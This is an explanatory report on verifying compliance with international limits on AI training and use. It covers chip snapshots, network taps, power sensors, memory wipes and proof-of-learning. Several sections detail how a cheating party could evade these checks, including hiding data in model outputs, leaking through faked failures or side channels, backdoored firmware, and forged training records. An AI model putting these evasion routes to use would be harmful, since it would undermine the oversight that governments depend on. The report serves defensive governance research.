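The verifier can check the claims in parallel, but the checks support one another. A prover that trains in secret on known chips must either leave the chips' time unexplained or describe it falsely, so accounting for that time achieves little unless someone also tests the descriptions. The accounting also makes false descriptions harder to produce, because forging a convincing training record may take a lot of computing, which the prover would have to explain too.

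Some rules require checking only some of these claims. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a company owns, the verifier only has to rule out hidden chips. To enforce a rule that a company must serve customers the model it advertises instead of a cheaper one, the verifier only has to confirm that the declared work took place. A ban on some kind of large-scale AI work generally requires checking all four.

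### Violations split into small parts

The argument above leaves out that every check misses violations below a certain size. Suppose the agreed limit is 10^26 FLOP and each check detects only violations at least that large. A prover could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training in undeclared time on known chips, then move the half-trained model to hidden chips and do another 6 × 10^25 there. The finished run would exceed the limit by 20%, and no check would detect it.

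Baker and colleagues suggest building in a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Two amounts each below 5 × 10^25 FLOP cannot add up to the limit of 10^26 FLOP. If a prover could split a violation across all four claims, each threshold would have to be a quarter of the limit, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Lower thresholds require checks to detect smaller violations, which are harder to tell apart from measurement error and honest mistakes.

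### The weakest link

A prover needs only one way to cheat, so it will look for the claim that the verifier checks worst. Suppose the verifier would detect a false description 95% of the time, a declared breach 90%, undeclared work on known chips 90% and a hidden data centre 30%. The average is 76%, but a prover who knew these figures would build the hidden data centre, and the verifier would catch it only about 30% of the time, even if the 95% check were improved to 99%.

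In the earlier deterrence example, a secret run was worth 100 units and exposure meant losing 400, so a 30% chance of detection would be just enough to deter cheating. If the run were worth 150, the chance would have to exceed 37.5%, and cheating would be worthwhile despite three checks of 90% or better.

Baker and colleagues present the weakest-link rule as an approximation. It leaves out violations split across several claims, and it assumes the prover cares only about the risk of getting caught. A hidden data centre costs far more than a false label on a declared job, so some provers might accept a higher risk to save money.

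The rule is still a useful test of any proposal, because many address only part of the problem. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to show that a known data centre did no undeclared work. The method does not show whether the declared work was allowed or whether the prover has other chips elsewhere. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not, on its own, protect a verifier against a hidden data centre.

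### Adding layers

The verifier can strengthen a weak check by adding another that works differently. If two independent methods each detect a violation 60% of the time, both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so at least one detects it 84% of the time. If one method has a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, adding a second independent method with the same chance would raise the total to 51%.

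Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four claims. In principle, then, one complete layer could be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The prover's own chips | Hard to secure; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
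| Analogue sensors | Physical readings such as power use | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff whom the verifier questions | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information gathered by spy agencies | Other countries cannot easily check it |

They call the layers "largely independent", based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They expect that provers could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially, and they say it is unclear how well the three layers that rely on people would work. The percentages in this section are therefore only illustrations.

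A second verification method adds less when it shares weaknesses with the first, and nothing if the two always fail together. Suppose one flaw disables both methods a quarter of the time, and that otherwise each independently has an 80% chance of detecting a violation. Each method alone detects 60% of violations (0.75 × 0.8). Together they detect 72% (0.75 × 0.96), compared with 84% if their failures were fully independent.

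Different layers of verification could share weaknesses. Network taps and sensors both need secure enclosures and trustworthy computers to analyse what they record, so a prover that could tamper with this equipment might defeat both layers. A secret project with a small, carefully vetted staff could escape detection by both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Chips designed to block forbidden work could stop a hidden data centre from breaking the rules, but Baker and colleagues note that somebody would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps older chips that lack the feature.

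Layers can also reinforce each other. Defeating a chip's security features may take engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them could reveal the scheme. That is a good reason to combine technical methods with ones that rely on people. But extra layers also produce more false alarms. If two independent methods each wrongly flag an honest prover 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so almost 10% of the time.

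### From training runs to everything AI chips do

Shavit's 2023 design covers similar ground to the four claims, but as a chain of guarantees about large training runs:

- A prover that wants to train a large forbidden model has to use chips that the verifier knows about, because governments track them from the factory onwards.
- Those chips save weight snapshots, which are copies or hashes of the model weights in their memory at random moments.
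- The prover must match each snapshot to the training transcript that produced it, at first by supplying only hashes.
- If the prover hides the snapshots from every chip in the run, inspectors will probably examine one of those chips and find out.
- If the prover submits a false transcript, tests will expose it, and a true one will reveal the violation.

The last step depends on recognising false transcripts, and Shavit left open the problem of how to do this securely and efficiently.

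Snapshots provide information about training because the weights at any moment depend on the data and settings that produced them. During inference the weights don't change, so a snapshot can help identify the model but not what people asked it to do. An approved model has the same snapshot whether it is running a fraud campaign or helping with homework. Shavit discusses inference only in a note, which suggests using snapshots to check the model's weights.

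The 2023 design also exempts some chips, because AI chips can do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until someone finds one, the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. If a company with 100,000 H100s could exempt 5% of them, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than eight months at full speed.

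More recent designs have to cover more. Cankaya's is meant to catch the secret use of approved models for banned purposes, even by a government and all its companies. The verifier would hold hashes of all traffic entering and leaving the prover's servers and pick random samples to examine. Computers in a sealed environment would rerun the declared job to see whether it gives the recorded output. They would then check whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the content showed a banned use.

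Reinforcement learning makes it harder to apply separate rules to training and inference, because a model trained this way generates many attempts at a task, which is itself inference. Baker and colleagues add that models increasingly produce training data for other models, so a company could declare a large inference service and use its answers to train a forbidden model. They conclude that sorting chip use into training and inference is too coarse to enforce most rules.

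According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested whether software can recognise AI training when users disguise their jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared jobs against the electric current that a chip draws, but its measurements come from a single Nvidia H200.

A banned use can also take very little compute. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations to process one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Writing a 10,000-token plan for an attack would take about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, or between one and two seconds of an H100's full capacity. No compute accounting system will detect a few missing seconds, or even a few missing hours, so the verifier would have to find such a use by examining the content of declared jobs. Cankaya leaves open how much secret inference or reinforcement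 learning would matter. Until the parties agree on that, they cannot decide how sensitive the checks must be.

### What "large-scale" leaves out

Baker and colleagues set the scale at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, whether in one place or many. This excludes the training of small specialised models and small-scale use of the most powerful ones, though they acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. They think on-chip features and network taps might be able to verify rules on small-scale use of advanced models. Sensors probably could not, because the work would fall within their margin of error, and methods that rely on people would struggle because so few people need to be involved.

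A much lower threshold would affect ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a rule that covered a few dozen AI chips would also have to prevent people from secretly pooling gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce international agreements, leaves out consumer cards and ordinary processors and defers the question of whether people could use them to break the rules.

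Older chips also limit how small a training run a verifier can promise to detect. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. If one prover had unmonitored chips equal to 5,000 H100s, it could do about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year at full speed. The verifier then could not promise to detect every run of 10^26 FLOP, however well it monitored the newer chips.

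### Why a fixed threshold erodes

A fixed FLOP limit goes out of date as algorithms improve, and faster chips further reduce the hardware needed for a violation. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips and 100 days to train today. If chips double in speed every two years and better algorithms halve the computation needed every year, then after four years the chips will be four times as fast and training will take a sixteenth of the operations. About 156 chips could then train an equally capable model in 100 days, far fewer than the thousands that count as large-scale. Shavit notes that inspectors would have to examine more and more chips to keep detecting runs that produce the same capability.

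The problem gets worse as the number of chips grows. If a verifier can account for 95% of a country's AI computing, the missing 5% is 5,000 chips when the country has 100,000 and 50,000 when it has a million. To keep the missing amount at 5,000 chips, the verifier would have to account for 99.5% of the million.

Shavit and Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on the largest training runs at any given time, which should remain the easiest to detect. The threshold would rise as those runs grew, and developers could then reach older capabilities with runs below it. Baker and colleagues mention that this could be delayed, though at a cost, by limiting the manufacture and purchase of AI chips, and perhaps also the large experiments that developers use to find better algorithms.

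## Recording what AI chips have done

A verifier can hold a prover to a threshold only if it has records of what the prover's chips did, and the prover must not be able to forge or omit any.

The recorder can sit inside the chip, on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, or on the power supply. The verifier can also make the prover erase its machines' memory periodically to remove any data hidden there.

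| Method | What it records | Who controls the recorder | What the verifier receives | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Model weights in a chip's memory at random moments | The chipmaker, through signed software | Hashes | Design published in 2023 |
| Network taps | Traffic into and out of a cluster | The verifier, while the prover watches the output | Hashes | Ordinary taps in commercial use; a version for rival states simulated |
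| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | The verifier | Readings, or only an alarm | Small tests |
| Memory wiping | Whether memory holds anything besides agreed random data | The verifier, which asks and times the questions | Answers from the prover's machine | Run on a hobby computer, timed on data-centre chips |

### Weight snapshots

A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards of millions or billions of numbers and put one shard on each chip. Training updates the shards at every step. Shavit notes that even if someone rounded each number in a shard to 0 or 1, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. Two different training runs are therefore extremely unlikely to produce the same shard, so a shard can serve as a fingerprint of its training run.

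In Shavit's design, a chip records its shard in four steps:

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny chance that its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) interrupts the work and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip copies its shard to its host, the ordinary processor that manages it, and the host saves the copy in the prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard, using the chip's processing power to do it quickly.
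4. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with a secret key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, it stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

The verifier receives only the hash but can later demand the shard itself. The shard has to match the hash, and the prover must then produce the training transcript that explains it.

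The timing has to be random because a prover could prepare for a scheduled snapshot. If every chip took one at midnight, the prover could load the weights of a permitted model at 11:59 and put the forbidden ones back a few minutes later. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. A single chip then has about a 5% chance of taking none in thirty days, but if a secret run uses thousands of chips for that long, at least one will almost certainly take a snapshot during it.

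Each snapshot also takes time. Chips in a training run work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one is frozen. If each of 10,000 chips took a snapshot every ten days, the run would be interrupted 1,000 times a day, or once every 86 seconds. If each interruption lasted a second, the run would lose about 1.2% of its time. To limit this, Shavit would have chips take snapshots as rarely as possible, but often enough that chips used in a large training run reliably hold one. A central server could signal all the chips to take snapshots together and less often, but the prover might then swap the weights after the signal arrives and before the snapshot is taken.

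The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the chip save a copy of the running program and note which regions the prover says contain the weights. Inspectors could then analyze the program to check the prover's claim. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could check and sign each program before a chip runs it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. That would be more invasive, because it would give the verifier some control over what software the prover could run.

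### Signed firmware and tampering

None of this works if the prover can install firmware that takes no snapshots. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's digital signature and refuses to run firmware that the chipmaker has not signed. The chipmaker would sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

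Two loopholes remain. The prover could reinstall older firmware that takes no snapshots, which the chipmaker may have signed, so the chip must block downgrades to it. The prover could also delay installing the new firmware until just before an inspection. To rule this out, the chip would have to send a signed message earlier confirming which firmware it was running (remote attestation). A chip that cannot do this might have to be permanently attached to a host processor that can.

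Signatures don't protect against the party that makes them. A government could secretly order its own chipmaker to sign firmware with a back door that turns off the snapshots. Shavit recognises this danger, which is greatest when the party being checked is a powerful state, but doesn't offer a way to remove it.

The prover could instead attack the chip physically, since the chip sits in its building. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would first compare the serial number, often burned into the chip, with the one they had asked to see. A match would show that they have the right chip and that the prover has not sold it. They would then read the stored hashes and look for damage to the parts that check the firmware. Tamper-evident packaging, which is visibly damaged when opened, would make an attack harder to hide. A prover that did not want inspectors in its data centre could remove the storage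 drives and send the server to a neutral site.

Cankaya is less confident in such evidence. The working draft includes seals as one useful layer of defence, but Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable attacker using unknown methods would leave a trace. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use.

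Snapshots would not cover the many older chips that lack the necessary features, or the chips that Shavit would exempt because firmware cannot reliably tell training from other heavy computing. To narrow that exemption, Shavit suggests that all chips could save copies of their memory and programs, whatever they were doing, and inspectors could determine later which ones had been training. Alternatively, the prover could wire exempt chips together in a way that makes large-scale training impractical, though inspectors would then need a way to check the wiring after the fact.

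### Where to put a network tap

A network tap does not rely on the chip, so engineers can add it to an existing data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, compares tapping three kinds of link. Links to the outside world carry prompts, answers and operators' commands. Links to storage carry training data and saved weights. Links between chips carry the intermediate values of the computation.

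The outside links are the cheapest to tap, because text takes up little space. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 Nvidia chips produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, this is 96 megabytes a second, which one ordinary network card could handle. Even if a data centre with 200,000 chips had a hundred times as much outside traffic as this rate implies, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000. That is roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by the AI company xAI.

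Cankaya's estimates for the other links are higher, at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost for the storage links and 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical links between chips. The links between chips carry so much data that taps could probably record only random samples.

Taps could also miss a great deal, because each one picks up only the traffic on its own link. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group, and a leading training run could take place entirely inside one group, where taps on the links between groups would miss it. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, which are much harder to tap than optical fibre. A splitter made of fused glass can send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre, but a device tapping copper has to read the signal electronically and send it on. Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before anyone could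 manufacture such a device.

Network taps are proven technology. The German stock exchange used 60 network devices to record and timestamp trading traffic, under rules that require such records for audits. This is a useful precedent because some traders try to hide what they are doing. But a stock exchange has to accept its regulator's rules and equipment, whereas a rival state would suspect that the tap was being used for spying.

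### The 2026 design for a tap between rivals

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a tap designed to address that suspicion. All data entering or leaving the data centre pass through a Secure Gateway Device. The data travel in packets, each with a payload (the content) and a header (addresses and technical settings). The device overwrites parts of the header, releases packets on a fixed schedule, and sends the verifier hashes of the payloads. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover keeps the payloads themselves.

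The device has to rewrite headers because they can carry hidden messages. For example, software often chooses a connection's port number, which is like a phone extension, more or less freely. If a sender used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, a thousand connections a second would leak about 10 megabytes a day. The timing of packets can also carry messages, so the device releases them on a schedule.

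Some of these header fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections. But if either party chose the values alone, it could hide messages in them. So each party commits to a random number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two numbers, writing 1 wherever their binary digits differ and 0 wherever they match. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 0011, the result is 0101. Neither party can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.

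If a hash covers very little text, the verifier could work out what the text says. Language models typically choose each token from about 200,000 options. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and read every answer. The designers estimate that a specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens in under a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper or hashing many packets together.

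The prover also has to keep its own records. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at full capacity could send up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year, most of it formatting. The designers estimate that the hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and they expect better formatting and compression to greatly reduce the volume.

The designers have simulated the device but not built it. Their Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while the 100,000-chip cluster they describe would send out about 320 billion, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that speed should not be an obstacle, because other engineers have built devices that rewrite headers at 100 billion bits a second and hashing hardware is fast enough. But the paper gives no measured rate of missed violations or false alarms, and the designers acknowledge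 that the whole system still needs testing.

### What could still get past the tap

The tap is meant to keep the results of a secret computation inside the data centre, where they would be of little use to the prover. It does not prevent the computation itself. The prover could still hide data in the model's answers. A language model often chooses its next word partly at random, so the prover could rig those choices to encode the data. The verifier can rerun the model to check its answers, but small rounding differences between runs make it hard to demand an exact match.

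The designers estimate that this allows about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. Checks that reproduce an answer exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

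A prover could also send messages by faking hardware failures. Based on published failure rates, the designers expect about 96 unexpected failures a day in a cluster of this size. The prover could send about 13 bits with each failure by choosing where to cut off an 8,000-token answer. That adds up to some 1,200 bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough for a short message.

Cankaya's research note puts leaks through a well-controlled outside link at roughly 100 bits a second, 400,000 times less than the worst case above. According to the note, the most important unknown in deciding whether outside taps are enough on their own is how much secret work such leaks would allow. Neither estimate covers hidden messages going in, which the 2026 design doesn't restrict because customers can type whatever they like.

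### Record everything, check samples later

Cankaya's working draft sums up its approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The tap hashes traffic without interpreting it, so the prover writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash the verifier picks, it fails the check, whatever its explanation.

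A tap this simple has few flaws for an attacker to exploit. A device that judged whether traffic was suspicious would need complex software, which would have more. Delaying the analysis also makes cheating riskier. A prover may know how to fool today's inspection software, but the verifier may check the same records again in three years, and the prover can't know what the software will detect by then.

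These advantages depend on storage, because the verifier cannot check a record once the prover has legitimately deleted the data behind it. The agreement therefore has to specify how long the prover must keep that data, though privacy laws may limit how long companies can hold customers' conversations. Storing all the traffic between chips would be impractical, so taps on those links would have to save samples themselves or rely on the prover to reproduce the data exactly.

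### Whether both sides need to trust the same chip

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware and hardware that both sides trust. In a draft, Cankaya advises the field to put little effort into building such chips for rival states. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

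Cankaya would instead let each side use its own device and watch the other's. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter on the tap's output gives the prover the same hashes that the verifier gets. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it will notice if the tap sends anything other than the correct ones.

A rigged tap might send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing or in the brightness of the light. To prevent this, the prover passes the signal through its own converter. The converter turns the light into electricity and back into light, and sends it on at times the tap cannot control. The prover's converter could also change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the tap for comparison.

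Several taps with parts from separate supply chains can hash the same traffic and compare results. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in the same way at the same time to falsify a record, which is much harder if the taps share no parts or code. The draft favours FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. According to the 2026 paper, a saboteur at the factory cannot know in advance which circuits to target.

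Recording with this design does not require a chip that both sides trust, but each side needs a simple device that it trusts itself. Both must be able to inspect the splitters and one-way links, and the verifier must be sure that no cable bypasses the tap. This is more realistic than requiring a jointly trusted chip, because glass is far easier to inspect than a processor. The design is untested, and Cankaya calls for engineering trials and attacks by hired experts. Cankaya also asks how to power the taps securely and how to raise an alarm when two devices disagree. When Cankaya wrote the draft, nobody had built the header-rewriting part directly into an FPGA, and the most advanced version Cankaya knew of was a reprogrammed network switch.

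### Power meters and estimates of work

Analogue sensors measure physical effects such as electric power, heat or radio waves. The verifier can attach a power meter to a supply cable and record power use over time without seeing any of the prover's data.

A record of power use is best at exposing false claims that chips were idle. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use about 700 kilowatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the prover declares that they were idle for a week and the meter shows close to full load, the declaration is false. But a prover who trained a forbidden model could claim that the chips were answering customers' questions, and the meter might show much the same load for either task. The prover could also keep power use steady by running pointless calculations, or bring in electricity through an unmetered cable.

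More detailed readings may help. Cankaya's draft describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used power, temperature, memory use and other readings to judge whether a chip was training or answering prompts, and how large its model was. Some such readings normally come from the chip or its software, which the prover controls, so a verifier would need independent sensors or a way to authenticate the readings before relying on them. The supply-current test mentioned earlier measured electricity directly, but on only one H200.

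The verifier can also estimate how much work the hardware could have done and compare it with the declared work. Suppose an H100 answers prompts with a 70-billion-weight model at 2,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the chip does 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 28% of its maximum. The other 72% may not have been available for secret work, because chips often wait for data from memory.

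Cankaya therefore proposes simulating the whole machine, including its memory and how fast data move through it. The simulation would estimate how many tokens the hardware should have produced under the declared conditions. If the hardware produced far fewer, the prover would have to explain the missing capacity. Rerunning sampled jobs would make the estimate more precise, because rounding errors in the results reveal how many requests the chip processed together and which software it used. Cankaya reports that others are working on this kind of accounting but have not yet published.

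### Wiping memory

A secret training run has to store its weights somewhere. If the verifier can erase all the memory in a cluster at an unpredictable time, the run loses its progress unless the prover has moved the weights out of the cluster, which the taps are meant to detect.

The verifier can prove that a memory is empty by filling it with random data, which it either supplies in full or has the prover's machine calculate from a short random seed. When the memory is full, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had kept space free for a hidden program would be missing some of the data.

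Calculating the data on the machine avoids a slow transfer, but the prover could then cheat by storing only part of the data and recalculating the rest when asked. Making each value a hash that depends on earlier hashes makes this too slow, because the prover would have to recalculate a long series of hashes to recover a missing value.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes the first experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company. The tests assumed a limit of one millisecond per answer. The processor could compute about 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in that time. The engineers arranged the data so that replacing a missing value in main memory took at least 65,536 hashes, which is too many.

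The engineers first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of a 2-gigabyte memory and all of an attached drive. They then measured its speed on data-centre hardware with H200 chips. Filling 130 gibibytes of main memory as a single block would have taken about 61 hours, but dividing the memory into blocks and filling them in parallel was much faster. Scaling up their measurements, they estimate that a GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia server unit, would take 43 minutes, excluding its drives. They corrected this figure after first publishing times that left out part of the security requirement.

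Drives take much longer to wipe. One with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 after its fast section filled up, and writing one terabyte took over an hour and a half. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take more than a day. A weekly 43-minute wipe would use 0.4% of a machine's time, but a weekly 24-hour wipe would use 14%, which few provers would accept. The engineers plan to test writing to several drives at once and wiping only part of each system at a time.

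The wipe has to cover everything at once, or the prover could keep moving its data to machines that have not yet been wiped. The time limit alone does not prevent this. Cankaya's draft puts the time to fetch data from another server at one or two millionths of a second, so another machine could easily supply an answer within a millisecond. The verifier would have to disconnect the machines being wiped from all others, or time the answers far more precisely. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

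Some memory has to hold the wiping program and basic system software. The engineers expect to keep that memory below one gibibyte, which is far too small for a leading model's weights but could hold a small hidden program. The experiments did not cover the memory in network switches.

### Side channels

A prover who cannot get data past the taps might use a side channel, which is an unintended path for information, such as radio waves from a circuit, small changes in the power supply, sound or heat. For example, a hidden program could vary a server's power use in a pattern that someone outside the building reads from the supply line.

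Cankaya argues that keeping such leaks below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or mask it with noise from jammers. The draft gives priority to radio waves and power lines, which can carry the most data. Sensors installed by the verifier would also monitor for suspicious signals, but would send out only an alarm so that they could not leak data themselves. Workers assemble and test the strictest existing power-line filters mostly by hand and in small numbers, so manufacturers would need to develop a version they could mass-produce quickly.

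Smuggling a one-terabyte model out of a data centre at 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years. A 10,000-token attack plan, at roughly 17 bits per token, would take less than three minutes. These defences are therefore far more reliable at keeping a stolen or secretly trained model inside the data centre than at stopping someone from using a model there to answer a few forbidden questions.

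### The gap between measured and declared work

Measured and declared work will never match exactly, because meters have errors, chips fail, and some reruns give slightly different results. So the parties have to agree on a tolerance, and a prover that knows the tolerance can try to keep its violation within it.

In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a tolerance of 2% would hide the work of 2,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days at full speed. Collecting more data would help with random errors, which tend to cancel out over time, but not with a meter that always reads 2% too low.

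Comparing independent records makes work harder to hide. A prover that hides work from the power meter still has to keep its network traffic, memory and output consistent with its declaration. It could blame a mismatch on a fault, and sometimes that would be true. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the equipment before using it, so that they learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Cankaya also wants them to agree on how much more the prover must disclose at each stage of an investigation. If honest clusters of a certain size normally have eight faults a day, a cluster with twenty reported faults needs a closer look. A cluster with eight also needs one if the faults always fall in the hours the verifier has chosen to examine.

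## Checking that a declared run took place as described

A verifier can use a hash of a chip's memory to check which weights the chip held at a certain moment, but not how they were produced. The prover may say that they come from training a weather model, and supply a transcript with the data and settings it says it used. The verifier then has to find out whether that training would have produced those weights, or whether the prover trained something else and made up the transcript afterwards.

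Shavit explains why repeating the whole run would not work as a test. It would take as much computing as the original run, and the prover would have to reveal its data and weights. Hardware noise would make even an honest repetition end with slightly different weights. A match would not prove that the declared run took place, because the prover might have found a second, false history that leads to the same weights. Researchers have therefore tried two less demanding approaches. The verifier can repeat small pieces of the training, or the prover can supply a mathematical proof that it did the calculations correctly.

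### Repeating a few pieces of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a method for settling disputes over stolen models. The company that trained a model can support its claim with a record of the training that a thief would not have. A company that pays others to do part of its training can use the same kind of record to check that they did the work. Applied to compliance, the method has five steps:

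1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights, every *k* steps.
2. For every step, the prover also records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers of the declared kind. If the training started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
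4. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the segments with the largest moves.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

A segment passes if

‖W_declared − W_repeated‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance the verifier sets in advance. For example, if a toy model has only two weights, and the declared checkpoint is (0.500, 0.200) while the repetition gives (0.503, 0.196), the distance is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. The segment would pass with a tolerance of 0.01 and fail with one of 0.001.

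Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 passes through their data, with 390 steps in each pass. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, each pass would have ten segments, and repeating one segment per pass would take a tenth of the original computation. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce storage, but noise would build up over longer segments.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes because honest training mostly changes the weights a little at a time, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces of training has to include a large change somewhere. The randomness test catches a thief who trains a stolen model a little further and truthfully records only that part, because the record then begins with trained weights. In the experiments, the test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps for one classifier and one step for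 the other.

### Why ε cannot simply be zero

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. An AI chip adds up thousands of products in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Two runs of the same training step can therefore produce slightly different weights, and the differences grow in later steps.

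Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001 for the smaller classifier and 0.002 for the larger one. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave errors of 0.955 and 0.815, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The method therefore compares short segments, with a tolerance above the error of an honest repetition and well below 1.

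Software settings that force chips to add numbers in a fixed order did not solve the problem in 2021. They reduced the whole-run error of the smaller classifier to 0.569 but made no difference to the larger one. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

More recent results are better. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that they made training exactly reproducible by separately choosing a repeatable version of each part of the training program. They tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights, using eight H100 chips. Each training step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192.

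If a run is exactly reproducible, ε can be zero and the verifier can compare hashes instead of distances. However, a full-scale training run uses far more than eight chips in one server. Developers of large models often split each layer across several chips, which then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that for large messages the standard software did this in a fixed order only with settings that lost 64% or 89% of the bandwidth between chips. They propose a special program to avoid the loss. Different types of chip also add in different orders, so the verifier would need to match the prover's hardware or imitate its rounding exactly.

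Chips also occasionally produce wrong results without signalling an error. Based on published rates, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a training run of about 10 million chip-hours. So even with ε set to zero, some honest segments would fail to match, and a cheat could pass off a deliberate change as a hardware error. Nobody yet has a statistical test that reliably distinguishes the two.

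### Forging a record within the tolerance

A tolerance above zero lets a forger fake training in small steps. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on proof-of-learning that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. The forger, who has the final weights but no genuine training record, picks a plausible starting point and places invented checkpoints along a straight line to the final weights, each within the tolerance ε of the next. For example, if the line is 10 units long and ε is 0.1, 200 checkpoints would be 0.05 apart. The forger then alters the training data so that when the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move and end close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

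Fang and colleagues note that this attack takes a lot of computing and does not always succeed. They demonstrated two attacks of their own. The first also exploits the tolerance, using invented updates that do not come from the training data, and takes much less computing. The second exploits the choice of segments. A forger who knows that the verifier repeats only the segments in which the model changed most can make those segments valid and fake many of the others. Choosing segments at random would prevent this, though a forger who faked only a few segments might still escape detection.

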